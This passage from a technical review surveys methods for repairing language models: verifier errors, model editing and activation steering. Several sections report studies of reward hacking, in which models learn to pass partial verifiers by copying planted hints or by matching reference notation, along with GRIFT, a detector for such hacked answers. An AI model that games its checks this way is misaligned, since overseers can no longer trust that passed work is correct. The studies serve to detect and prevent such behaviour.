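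In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) also separated choosing which weights to edit from calculating their new values. They had an agent edit a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model so that it could classify emotions in short texts. The model's score rose from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying a standard regression formula to the rows of weights that the agent had selected gave a score of 0.424. The agent was therefore not needed to calculate the values, and an automatic search might also have found the rows.

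The agent also edited the model to improve its BLEU score on differential equations. The score rose by 24–32% on second-order equations. But when Koltcov and colleagues substituted the model's solutions back into the equations, they found no increase in the share that was correct. The edits had only brought the notation closer to that of the reference answers.

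## When the verifier is wrong

Most verifiers' scores don't fully match what people want, as with BLEU on differential equations, and following the score's gradient tends to make the mismatch worse.

### Why gradients lead to a verifier's mistakes

Suppose a learned verifier's score $V$ is the answer's true quality $Q$ plus an error $e$. Then

$$\nabla V=\nabla Q+\nabla e.$$

A verifier's score is the sum of the output's true quality and the verifier's error. A repair program can calculate only this sum, so it increases the error as readily as the quality. Once real improvements become hard to find, most further gains in the score come from error.

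The verifier's errors also grow during the repair, because a learned verifier's scores are most reliable near its training examples. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so some direction will probably lead away from those examples and still raise the score. CFRL's frozen critic failed this way.

A score-function gradient can reinforce only answers that the model has sampled, so a flaw in a test suite does no harm until the model samples an answer that exploits it. A pathwise gradient, however, can lead directly to inputs that nobody has sampled or checked.

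### False acceptance and false rejection

A repair loop stops too early if the verifier passes a wrong answer, which is called a false acceptance. If the verifier fails a correct answer, called a false rejection, the program keeps changing an answer that was already right.

False acceptances matter most on hard problems. Suppose a verifier passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the model's attempts are correct, about 95% of the accepted answers will be too. If only 5% are correct, the share falls to

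$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.05}\approx 51\%.$$

Repair is most useful on problems that the model rarely solves, which is also where an accepted answer is least trustworthy.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two error rates into one number. If wrong answers pass with probability $\delta_{FP}$ and correct ones fail with probability $\delta_{FN}$, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

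$$J=1-\delta_{FP}-\delta_{FN}.$$

$J$ is 1 minus the sum of the verifier's false acceptance and false rejection rates, so error rates of 30% and 20% give a $J$ of 0.5. In one analysis, noise mainly slows learning while $J$ is positive, and the outcome reverses when $J$ falls below zero. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise found the same boundary. Both kinds of error lower $J$, so false rejections are worth fixing too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on noisy verifiers, lists a method called TinyV that improved training by reducing false rejections.

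Artificial noise is random, but a real verifier usually repeats its mistakes. A test suite that contains only lists of odd length accepts the faulty median function every time. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.99. But if it always accepts the same 1%, a model can earn full reward by learning to write those answers. A check that covers only part of the task can do much more harm than you would expect from its average error rate.

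### Checking only the last two digits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studied one such partial check. The model had to use a table to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, giving a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt also contained a hint whose last pair was right and whose other digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward.

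To see what training does in such a case, let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$, and it falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots mean rates of change. For example, if $p$ rises from 0.7 to 0.8 while $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward improves but the share of correct answers falls from 35% to 32%.

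The reward depends only on $p$, so it does not favor correct answers over wrong ones that pass. The more common of the two can still displace the other, because it appears in more of the samples. Suppose a model asked for a median function writes the correct one 20% of the time, the faulty one 30% of the time, and something that fails the odd-length tests the other 50%. If each answer has its own logit, one gradient step of size 1 changes these shares to about 23%, 36% and 41%. Both accepted functions gain at first, but the faulty one gains more. Once few failing answers are left, the faulty function starts to displace the correct one.

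A real model produces all its answers with the same weights, so the outcome also depends on how much the gradients for correct and wrong answers overlap. Moya and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-0.5B. They first trained it on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, using 320 answers in all. In some runs they also audited a random selection of the accepted answers, checking each answer in full and giving the training program its true label.

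| Average of five runs (%) | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| GRPO with the partial check | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| With every accepted answer audited | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| With half audited | 99.1 | 93.9 |
| With a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 |

The audits work by estimating $h$, the gradient of the probability of a wrong but accepted answer. If $g$ is the gradient of the acceptance probability, then $g-h$ is the gradient of the probability of a correct answer. Because correct and wrong answers share weights, simply subtracting $h$ can also lower acceptance for a while. The method therefore subtracts only the part of $h$ that is perpendicular to $g$:

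$$h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g.$$

To first order, this leaves the acceptance rate unchanged and moves probability from wrong accepted answers to correct ones. The refinement sped up early progress but did not improve the final result. Subtracting all of $h$ gave 98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter of the audits.

With full audits, the training program has the true label of every answer that passes, so the model unsurprisingly learns the task. More usefully, about 72 audits per run were nearly as good as 293. The experiment was favourable in some ways, because the audits were never wrong and the model already solved 30% of the problems. It was also set up to produce hacking, since the model had been taught to copy the hints.

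Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't show whether the accepted answers were correct. The record contains the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients, and all of these would be the same either way. For instance, a log of passed odd-length tests is identical whether the user needs a function for all lists or only for odd ones. No monitor that relies only on such a log can be guaranteed to detect wrong accepted answers, and no method of limiting the updates can be guaranteed to reduce wrong accepted answers without also reducing correct ones. The remedies that work all add knowledge about the task from another source, which removes this obstacle.

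### Small errors in a long answer

Some methods use a learned verifier at every step. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that this can greatly magnify small errors. They consider a verifier that estimates the chance that an unfinished answer will end up correct. A program steers the model by multiplying the probability of each possible next token by the verifier's estimate for the resulting text.

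In one of their examples, the model chooses among the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and an answer is correct if it contains no *c*. Ideally, the steered model would write *a* and *b* equally often. If the verifier overrates any text ending in *a* by 10%, the steered model picks *a* 52.4% of the time. Each estimate is off by at most 10%, but the errors multiply with each letter, so a 100-letter answer of all *a*'s becomes $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, times as likely as one of all *b*'s. Both answers are correct, so the harm here is a loss of variety, but errors that favour bad steps could build up in the same way.

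In another example, the verifier's estimate lags one token behind. It is then useless for choosing the next token, but it can reveal that the last one was a mistake. The proposed method, VGB, makes use of this by allowing the program to delete tokens. If the text so far is $s$ and the verifier's estimate for it is $V(s)$, the options have these weights:

$$\text{delete the last token: } V(s),\qquad \text{add token } v:\; p(v\mid s)\,V(sv).$$

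The program picks an option with probability proportional to its weight. If the estimates are accurate, the weights for adding a token sum to $V(s)$, so the program is as likely to go back as forward. If the verifier estimates a 40% chance of success for $s$ but an average of only 10% for its continuations, the program goes back 80% of the time.

VGB moves to an overrated text too often, but the same estimate also makes it more likely to leave that text by deletion, and over many moves the two effects cancel. If an exact verifier checks the finished answer and the errors in the step estimates are bounded, VGB produces each correct answer with almost the right probability, however long the answer is. Without an exact final check, the guarantee is weaker.

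VGB is slow because the number of moves grows at least with the square of the answer's length. A 1,000-token answer could take on the order of a million moves. Rohatgi and colleagues used a faster version that stops at the first complete answer, and tested it on short outputs from small models. When Qwen2.5 0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer than ordinary steering to the right mix of lengths (an error of 69.8 against 92.2), but it was no better on the types of object tested and produced about the same number of distinct cases. VGB doesn't use gradients. RE-Control does, and it also uses a critic at every token and never goes back, so its errors could build up in the same way, but the experiments didn't test gradient-based methods.

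### Optimising through a frozen reward model

The clearest measurements of a gradient exploiting a learned verifier come from video generation. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter text-to-video model that gradually removes noise from a compressed representation of the video. The reward model scores this representation before it is decoded into pictures. *CORE* froze the reward model and backpropagated its score through one noise-removal step into the video model's weights. An additional loss kept the video model close to real videos.

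| Updates | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

Dynamic degree, the percentage of test videos with noticeable motion, fell by more than half. Subject consistency rose, but only because an object that barely moves looks much the same in every frame. In another run against a frozen reward model, the videos kept their motion but imaging quality fell by about 8 points, so it is hard to predict which flaw gradient updates will exploit. Without the additional loss, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates and had collapsed by update 100.

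The reward model was unreliable from the start. It picked the preferred video in 76% of the pairs not used in training, and before the first update it gave generated videos a higher average score than real ones (0.666 against 0.551). After 1,000 updates the gap had widened, with averages of 0.781 for generated videos and 0.540 for real ones.

Su and colleagues say the failure is so fast because the representation is continuous, no decoder separates it from the reward model, and the gradient takes a short path to the weights. All three reasons can also apply when a program backpropagates from a critic into a language model's hidden states, and the collapse with CFRL's frozen critic suggests that the same failure can occur with text. The risk is lower for methods such as LatentSeek, which turn their latents into tokens before the verifier judges the answer. An exact test provides no gradient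 to exploit, though a model can still learn to pass an incomplete test.

The study's numbers don't transfer to GradCuit. Text has no equivalent of a video that stops moving, and the study updated weights hundreds of times, while GradCuit updates a dozen vectors at most ten times. Nobody has measured how quickly a conventional language model's hidden states drift to where a critic's scores become meaningless.

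### Retraining the verifier

If a verifier fails because the model's outputs no longer resemble the examples the verifier was trained on, an obvious remedy is to keep training it on the model's latest outputs. Han and colleagues did this for CFRL's critic, using new verdicts from an exact verifier. Su and colleagues had no exact verifier, so they trained the reward model to rank preferred real videos above both generated videos and low-quality real ones.

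Retraining alone only delayed the collapse. Dynamic degree first rose to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate, and then fell below 20. The full method, CORE, therefore rewards a generated video only until its score matches that of a real video for the same prompt. It also keeps the features of the two videos similar.

CORE still produced plenty of motion at step 600, with a dynamic degree of 86.7. Su and colleagues report an average quality score of 84.1, compared with 81.4 for the original model, but the two CORE runs in their full results average only 81.0 and 81.4. The method therefore seems to have prevented collapse without a clear gain in quality score. They didn't follow CORE beyond step 600, and one run without the extra safeguards looked good at step 400 but had collapsed by step 750.

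### Requiring a proof

Rewarding the majority answer can reinforce a shared mistake. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the majority answer only if a program can prove it in Lean. The model answers each problem eight times. One language model translates the problem and the most common answer into a formal statement, another checks the translation, and a third tries to prove the statement. If a proof passes Lean's check, answers that match the proven one get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

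Lean checks proofs reliably, but the translation into Lean may be wrong, and a valid proof of the wrong statement is a false acceptance. About 84.5% of the answers the proof system accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. The proof system accepted 88.0% of correct answers, and the judge accepted 96.1%. With one attempt at each proof, the system accepted only about 30% of correct answers, although the trained model ended up about as accurate.

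A missing proof therefore doesn't mean the answer is wrong. When no proof is found, JURY-RL slightly penalises the majority answer and gives the others rewards that sum to zero, favouring the more common ones. Suppose four answers are A, three are B and one is C, and no proof of A is found. With the published settings, the rewards are about −0.003 for each A, +0.086 for each B and −0.248 for C. This mainly promotes the runner-up, which is also unverified. When the majority was wrong, 78–85% of the groups contained no correct answer, so the reward often goes to another wrong answer.

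| Average over nine test sets (%) | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with known answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Language model as judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, or majority vote if none | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof, or no reward if none | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL roughly matched training with known answers. Chen and colleagues take the low scores in the fourth row as evidence that rewarding an unproven majority is harmful. But according to their formula, the version in that row rewards the majority answer whether or not a proof exists, which makes it the same as a plain majority vote. Yet the two differ by 7 points on Qwen2.5 7B. Either the runs differed in some other way or results vary a lot from run to run. If results vary that much, JURY-RL's lead of one or two points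 over its rivals could be chance.

### Flagging hacked answers by their gradients

A model can also exploit a verifier while writing reasoning that looks sound. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, created such cases by hiding the correct answer to each maths problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. To test whether the model had relied on this hint, they replaced it with a wrong answer and checked whether the response changed.

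The GRIFT detector uses small LoRA matrices in five layers to calculate the gradient that would make a response more probable. It compresses this gradient into a short vector, the fingerprint, and sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. In the experiments, strong language models then inspected 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster contained the hacks. This inspection supplies the outside information that a training record lacks.

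On code and logic problems, GRIFT's F1 score was about 80%. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the detector flags. The best alternative, which cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model already has the answer, scored about 60%. GRIFT became less accurate once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because its clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size.

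To reduce hacking, Wang and colleagues stopped training early, sampled new responses, removed those GRIFT flagged, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining correct ones. True accuracy counts only answers that don't depend on the hidden number or, for code, on a similar hint.

| True accuracy (%) | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Training to the end with hints | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| Stopping early | 30.5 | 19.6 |
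| Then fine-tuning on randomly chosen responses | 32.0 | 15.9 |
| Then fine-tuning on responses chosen by GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 |
| Training without hints | 48.4 | 36.5 |

In maths, stopping early accounts for about four-fifths of the recovery, and GRIFT accounts for most of the rest. The result is still well below that of training without the flaw, so fixing a known flaw in the verifier or the prompts is better than filtering afterwards. Leaving the hacks in may also do wider harm, since Moya and colleagues cite earlier work in which learned hacking spread to other kinds of misbehaviour.

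### Early stopping and held-out checks

Early stopping works only if something other than the reward shows when to stop. The reward was still rising when the maths model's true accuracy collapsed and when the videos stopped moving. In these experiments, swapping the hints provided this check.

For code, the equivalent is a set of tests that the repair program never uses. Someone repairing the median function could give the program one set of lists and keep another, with different lengths and repeated values, for the final check. A held-out set helps only if it covers cases that the first set misses, because the same faulty function would also pass tests on more lists of odd length.

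Held-out tests also become less reliable each time they are used to choose between repairs. If each wrong repair has an independent 5% chance of passing them, the chance that at least one of 20 wrong repairs passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

A repair program that runs until the held-out tests pass is in effect using them as part of its verifier, so it needs new held-out tests.

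## Damage to other abilities and ways to limit it

A patch for the median function can pass fresh held-out tests and still make the model worse at French or sorting.

### Why a patch affects unrelated inputs

Suppose one layer multiplies its input vector $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. When the model is about to write the faulty return line, the input is $k^*$, and the repair has to add a correction $r$ to the output. It needs a change $\Delta$ with $\Delta k^*=r$. Many matrices satisfy this, and the smallest, as measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

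$$\Delta=\frac{r\,k^{*\top}}{k^*\cdot k^*}.$$

Any other solution contains an extra part that does nothing to $k^*$ and only makes the change larger. On a different input $k$, the smallest change adds

$$\Delta k=\frac{k^*\cdot k}{k^*\cdot k^*}\,r.$$

Each input receives a fraction of the correction meant for the median function, equal to its overlap with the median request. The overlap is 1 for the median request itself and 0 for an input perpendicular to it. An input from a French translation with an overlap of 0.1 would receive a tenth of the correction.

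A tenth of a correction will rarely change the most probable token, but patches add up. Suppose a model has 100 patches of equal size, each with an overlap of 0.1 with the French input and each pushing in an independent direction. The pushes partly cancel, and their combined length, in units of one correction, is about

$$0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1.$$

Together, the 100 pushes now move the French input as far as the correction moved the median request, but in an arbitrary direction. If they all pointed the same way, their total would be ten times the size of one correction. Test-time training avoids this build-up by deleting each update after use.

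If inputs were random vectors of 4,096 numbers, a typical overlap would be about 0.016, and it would take about 4,000 patches to reach one full correction. Real inputs overlap more. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model's internal vectors concentrate near a small part of the available space, so the vectors for unrelated requests often overlap considerably.

An editor can reduce the leak by looking for the change that disturbs ordinary inputs least, even if it is not the smallest. If $\Sigma$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, that change is

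$$\Delta=\frac{r\,k^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}}{k^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}k^*}.$$

In a simple example, each input consists of two numbers, $k_1$ and $k_2$, which are uncorrelated in ordinary text and have average squares of 9 and 1. The median input is (1, 1). The smallest change adds $(0.5k_1+0.5k_2)\,r$, where $r$ is the full correction, so the median input receives $r$ and the input (3, 0) receives $1.5r$. The weighted change adds $(0.1k_1+0.9k_2)\,r$, which still gives the median input $r$ but gives (3, 0) only $0.3r$. The average squared disturbance in ordinary text falls from $2.5\|r\|^2$ to $0.9\|r\|^2$.

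ROME and MEMIT already weight their edits in this way, and both still do considerable damage after many edits.

### What the usual measurements miss

Researchers usually look for damage in three ways. They rerun general benchmarks, measure perplexity on ordinary text, or compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit. The usual comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

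$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)},$$

where $p$ is the original probability of token $v$ and $p'$ the new one. It is zero only if every probability is unchanged, so it can detect shifts that are too small to alter any benchmark answer.

All three are averages over text chosen in advance, but an edit may do damage on other text. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests for damage close to the edit. Its method, OVE, stops a model from reciting memorised text by changing the write vectors of neurons that contribute to the recitation. OVE doesn't use gradients or fix errors, but it changes the same kind of weights as ASTRA.

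Hakimi and colleagues found that making at most five changes per text in OLMo-7B moved scores on three general tests by less than 0.4 percentage points. They then looked at other passages where a suppressed token was the correct next token and the original model had predicted it. The edits disrupted 19.3% of those predictions, and 53.3% with up to 20 changes per text. A patch that lowers the probability of a plain return statement could similarly leave benchmark scores intact while breaking functions that need one. Evaluations should therefore supplement general benchmarks with cases that use the same tokens as the repair but need the original behaviour.

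### How damage accumulates

Hakimi and colleagues also applied 100 edits to one copy of OLMo-7B without restoring the weights between edits. They compared OVE with REVS, an earlier method that makes many more, generally smaller adjustments. The table shows the rise in perplexity, averaged over three orderings of the same edits. The original model's perplexity was 16.6.

| Edits so far | OVE, up to 5 changes each | OVE, up to 20 changes each | REVS |
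|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.0 |
| 25 | +0.9 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| 50 | +1.3 | +3.2 | +1.0 |
| 100 | +52.9 | +255.2 | +2.1 |

The effects of the first 50 edits poorly predicted those of the next 50. The order of the edits also mattered greatly. With up to five changes per edit, the final rise was 1.5 in one ordering and 107.7 in another, so someone who tested only one ordering could have concluded that 100 edits were safe. REVS was much more stable, but it left 26.0% of the memorised passages recoverable, compared with 3.7% for the milder version of OVE.

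Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, link this kind of collapse to growth in the edited weights. The original MEMIT calculates each edit without accounting for earlier ones. If each edit can change the weights by up to a fixed amount, the total change can grow in proportion to the number of edits, $t$.

AlphaEdit and other later methods also try not to disturb the inputs of previous edits. The set of protected inputs grows with every edit, so the largest possible change shrinks roughly as $1/t$, and the total can grow no faster than

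$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1t\approx\log t.$$

Between 100 and 10,000 edits, the first limit grows a hundredfold and the second roughly doubles.

Liu and colleagues propose a third approach, whose limit doesn't grow at all. After every edit, the weights are the same as if the program had calculated all the edits together from the original model. To achieve this without starting again each time, the program keeps a running matrix $A$, which sums $kk^\top$ over the protected inputs and all the edits, including the new one. If $\Delta$ is the total change so far and $r$ is the correction that the original model would need, the new edit adds

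$$(r-\Delta k)\,k^\top A^{-1}.$$

The term $\Delta k$ is what earlier edits already add at this input. Subtracting it prevents the new edit from duplicating those changes or leaving unwanted ones in place. The result exactly matches a joint calculation only if the edits are all in one layer or each layer has its own independent target.

On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time. The new approach, applied to MEMIT, kept Qwen3-8B working through 10,000 edits. Between the 1,000th and 10,000th edit, the share of edited facts the model answered correctly fell from 98.8% to 91.3%, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. Even with a fixed upper limit, the weights still grew, by about a quarter in the first edited layer.

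Locality, measured here as the share of unrelated inputs on which the model kept its original output, was much worse. On CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, it was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. On a second set of facts, it stayed near 38%. The method prevents collapse, but a model can lose many of its original answers even when its benchmark scores stay steady.

### Protecting earlier edits as well as ordinary text

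*ManiEdit* edits long passages rather than single facts. It uses $\Sigma$ to penalise disturbance to ordinary inputs, as in the two-number example. In a separate step, it protects earlier edits by removing the directions of their inputs from the new edit's input. If an earlier edit used the input (1, 0) and the new one uses (1, 1), only the part (0, 1) remains, and a change built on that part alone has no effect on (1, 0).

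The protection isn't exact in practice. ManiEdit removes the old directions before it applies the $\Sigma$ weighting, which can bring some of them back, and it doesn't remove them again before changing the weights. If the new input consists almost entirely of old directions, removing them can also leave too little of it to make the edit.

ManiEdit chooses where in a passage to make its edits as well. For a correction $r$ at input $k$, the smallest possible average disturbance is

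$$\frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{k^\top\Sigma^{-1}k}.$$

With the numbers from the earlier example, the minimum damage from a correction is $\lVert r\rVert^2$ at (3, 0) but only $0.11\lVert r\rVert^2$ at (0, 3), because ordinary text rarely has a large second number. ManiEdit therefore splits each passage at tokens with unusual inputs. This choice improved the overlap between the model's answers and the target text by an average of 4.6 points on a 100-point scale.

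Liu, Zhang and their colleagues made 500 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B and tested along the way how well it judged sentiment, grammar and whether two sentences mean the same thing. With either AnyEdit, another editor for long text, or RECT, which discards the smallest parts of each change, scores on all three tasks fell to near zero after only 100 edits. With MOSE, they had collapsed by 500. With ManiEdit, scores stayed within 1–2% of the original model's throughout, with 82.5% on the grammar task compared with 83.6% before editing.

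ManiEdit's advantage over MOSE was less consistent on the edits themselves. For reworded questions on Qwen2.5-7B, MOSE's answers were closer in meaning to the target on two of three test sets. The results for all the rival methods come from the ManiEdit paper's own runs. Those runs used edits with much more text than a typical factual edit, so 100 edits is not a general limit for AnyEdit or RECT.

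### Null-space projection

AlphaEdit is the best-known method that tries to block interference altogether. It collects layer inputs from ordinary text, finds their strongest directions, and removes those directions from every edit. This is called null-space projection because the edit has no effect along the protected directions. In the two-number example, it would remove the first direction and add $k_2\,r$. The median input (1, 1) would still receive the full correction, while (3, 0) would receive none.

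Protecting many directions leaves few for the repair to use. If the median input were (1, 0), AlphaEdit would remove all of it and the edit would do nothing. AlphaEdit protects a direction only if ordinary text uses it more strongly than a threshold, $\tau$, so a lower $\tau$ protects more directions.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit's usual threshold protects very little. In the layer of Llama 3 8B they examined, only a few dozen of about 14,000 directions exceeded it, and switching off AlphaEdit's projection hardly changed the results. AlphaEdit also penalises large weight changes, and varying the strength of that penalty strongly affected both edit success and locality. Lowering the threshold to protect more directions improved locality but made the edits much less successful.

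The geometric explanation of why AlphaEdit works is mostly wrong at its usual settings. Repairs use the same directions as ordinary text, so the projection can't completely separate the two.

### Protecting sensitive weights

FisherEdit, which Yang and colleagues propose instead, protects individual weights. It estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to weight $W_{ij}$ by averaging the squared gradient of the loss over 1,000 exam questions:

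$$F_{ij}=\text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^2\right].$$

It then adds $\lambda\sum_{ij}F_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^2$ to the edit's loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the changes to two weights must add up to 1, and the weights have sensitivities of 9 and 1. The penalty is smallest when the first weight changes by 0.1 and the second by 0.9. Minimizing an unweighted penalty would change both by 0.5, which would make the weighted penalty almost three times as large.

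The penalty approximates the KL divergence that the edit causes. For small changes, and ignoring interactions between weights,

$$\text{KL}\approx\tfrac12\sum_{ij}F_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^2.$$

Interactions between weights can matter, however. If two weights have nearly the same effect on the output, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes the output little, while raising both changes it about twice as much as raising one. FisherEdit gives both changes the same penalty. It also measures sensitivity only once, on the original model, so its estimates may become outdated as edits accumulate. It does not specifically protect weights that matter only for abilities absent from the exam questions.

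After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, FisherEdit scored 75.7% for locality on CounterFact and AlphaEdit scored 73.3%. Nearly all the edits succeeded with both methods. A version of FisherEdit that penalised all weights equally scored 72.2%, so the sensitivity estimates added about 3.5 points. FisherEdit's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000, a smaller rise than for AlphaEdit or RECT. These figures also come from the method's own developers, and the perplexity comparison leaves out any damage from the first 200 edits.

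FisherEdit did less well on Ripple, another set of factual edits. With Olmo 3 7B, its locality was 42.3%, compared with 33.4% for AlphaEdit. An editor that succeeded on only 6.9% of the edits, and so presumably changed little, scored 82.6%. Even FisherEdit therefore changed about half of the behaviour that the test measures.

### Penalising changes in predictions

A repair program can also measure the KL divergence directly and add it to the loss. During training, it runs the original and edited models on the same unrelated text and penalises any difference between their predictions. IRepair's stronger version uses such a penalty. Unlike FisherEdit's formula, the measured divergence accounts for interactions between weights and remains accurate for large changes.

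But the penalty applies only to text that the program samples. If the sample contains no sorting functions, it provides no evidence about whether the median patch affects them. Averaging can also hide rare damage. An average divergence of 0.001 might mean a negligible change on every token, or no change on 999 tokens and a large one on the thousandth.

*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song et al., 2025) uses a divergence penalty together with a gate. The method, LKS, trains a small network to replace the hidden state of a named person, place or thing with one that carries a corrected fact. The penalty discourages changes to other facts about the same entity. For example, an edit that changes a film festival's location from Montreal to Ottawa should not change its founding year.

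### Gates that activate a patch only when needed

LKS's gate searches the prompt for the names of edited entities, allowing for small differences in spelling. If it finds none, the original model runs unchanged. In one comparison, Liu, Song and their colleagues used each method to make 10,000 factual edits at once. WISE, one of the alternatives, stores its edits in a separate set of weights.

| After 10,000 edits (%) | Edited facts correct | Reworded questions correct | Other facts about the entity unchanged |
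|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B: MEMIT | 38.1 | 32.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 2 7B: AlphaEdit | 12.1 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 7B: WISE | 44.8 | 41.8 | 73.9 |
| Llama 2 7B: LKS | 97.9 | 93.8 | 73.7 |
| Mistral 7B: MEMIT | 38.9 | 34.2 | 19.8 |
| Mistral 7B: AlphaEdit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B: WISE | 43.2 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Mistral 7B: LKS | 92.3 | 91.1 | 50.4 |

LKS also kept nearly all of the models' ability in arithmetic, sentiment analysis and logical inference. But it changed half of the other facts about the edited entities on Mistral and a quarter on Llama. The gate can't prevent this, because a question about the festival's founding year contains the same name as one about its location. In such cases only the penalty protects the original answer.

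MEMIT's results here conflict with those in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, where calculating 10,000 edits jointly left Llama 3 8B still working. The two papers used different models, facts and software, and each reported the result that favoured its own proposal. Claims about how many edits a method can handle need independent tests on the same model and data.

A name is also a poor trigger for a patch that corrects a coding error. A gate triggered by the word "median" would activate the patch for a question about median income but not for a request to find the middle value of a sorted list.

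Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, used much stricter gates, which respond to the model's internal state. An AI agent, Claude Code, added new neurons and attention components to two small models without using backpropagation, giving them abilities such as multiplying 20-digit numbers. A gate multiplies the output of nearly every addition. A simple gate has the form

$$g(h)=\max(0,\;a\cdot h-b),$$

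where $a$ and $b$ are fixed and $h$ is the hidden state. If $a\cdot h$ is below $b$, the gate is exactly zero and so is everything the addition contributes.

Rivadeneira Quintero combined the additions for six reasoning tasks in each model. The KL divergence from the original models was exactly zero on 1,023,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and the models' answers to 15,845 questions from five other tests did not change. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on a broad set of reasoning tasks rose from 20.0 to 41.1, almost entirely because of gains on the six tasks.

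The gates are less reliable on inputs that closely resemble a task's format, which can trigger them by mistake. Of the 45 additions tested separately, 4 had small side effects. Some additions also became less accurate when the task was reworded. A repair for the median function would need a gate that activates for the request in any wording but not for similar requests, which is harder than detecting a fixed test format.

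### Storing patches separately

If each repair has its own patch and the program applies at most one at a time, the patches' effects can't accumulate. GRACE does this by storing a hidden state and a replacement for each edit, and using the replacement only when a new hidden state is very close to the stored one. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*'s tests on Llama 2 7B, GRACE got 97.6% of edited facts right after 100 edits, but only 0.2% of reworded questions about them.

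*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) introduces SoftEdit, which stores a small weight change instead. It is meant for questions with several plausible answers, such as a difficult diagnosis, where the model should give each answer an appropriate probability. Each edit changes the output layer's weights only for the tokens in those answers. An edit covering 20 different tokens in a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers would require storing 81,920 numbers. When a new question is close enough to a stored one, the program adds the stored change to the original weights while the model answers.

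The problem then shifts from interference between patches to retrieving the right one. Qiu and colleagues found that questions with very similar hidden states can have quite different answers. Requests for a list's median and its maximum might have similar hidden states, but only the median function needs a check for even length. A larger retrieval distance would therefore improve generality but reduce locality.

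SoftEdit tries to solve this within the patch by training each change on extra prompts that state which answer is correct, so that the patch learns to respond to such details instead of always favouring the same answers. This helps only with differences that the patch learns to detect from these prompts. The repair also depends on the retrieval program, so anyone who copies only the model's weights gets a model that still makes the original errors.

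### Side effects of changing hidden states

A steering vector leaves the weights alone, but it can disturb other behaviour more directly than a patch does. Suppose a program adds $m\,d$ to a hidden state, where $d$ is a direction of length 1 and $m$ is the strength, and that a later layer detects some unrelated feature along another direction, $f$. The reading for that feature changes by

$$m\,(f\cdot d).$$

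This shift is the same for every input, unlike the effect of a patch. If $f\cdot d$ is 0.1 and $m$ is 5, the reading moves by 0.5 at every token where the program adds the vector.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to choose the least harmful shift. They measure the expected damage of moving a hidden state from $h$ to $x$ as

$$(x-h)^\top\Sigma\,(x-h),$$

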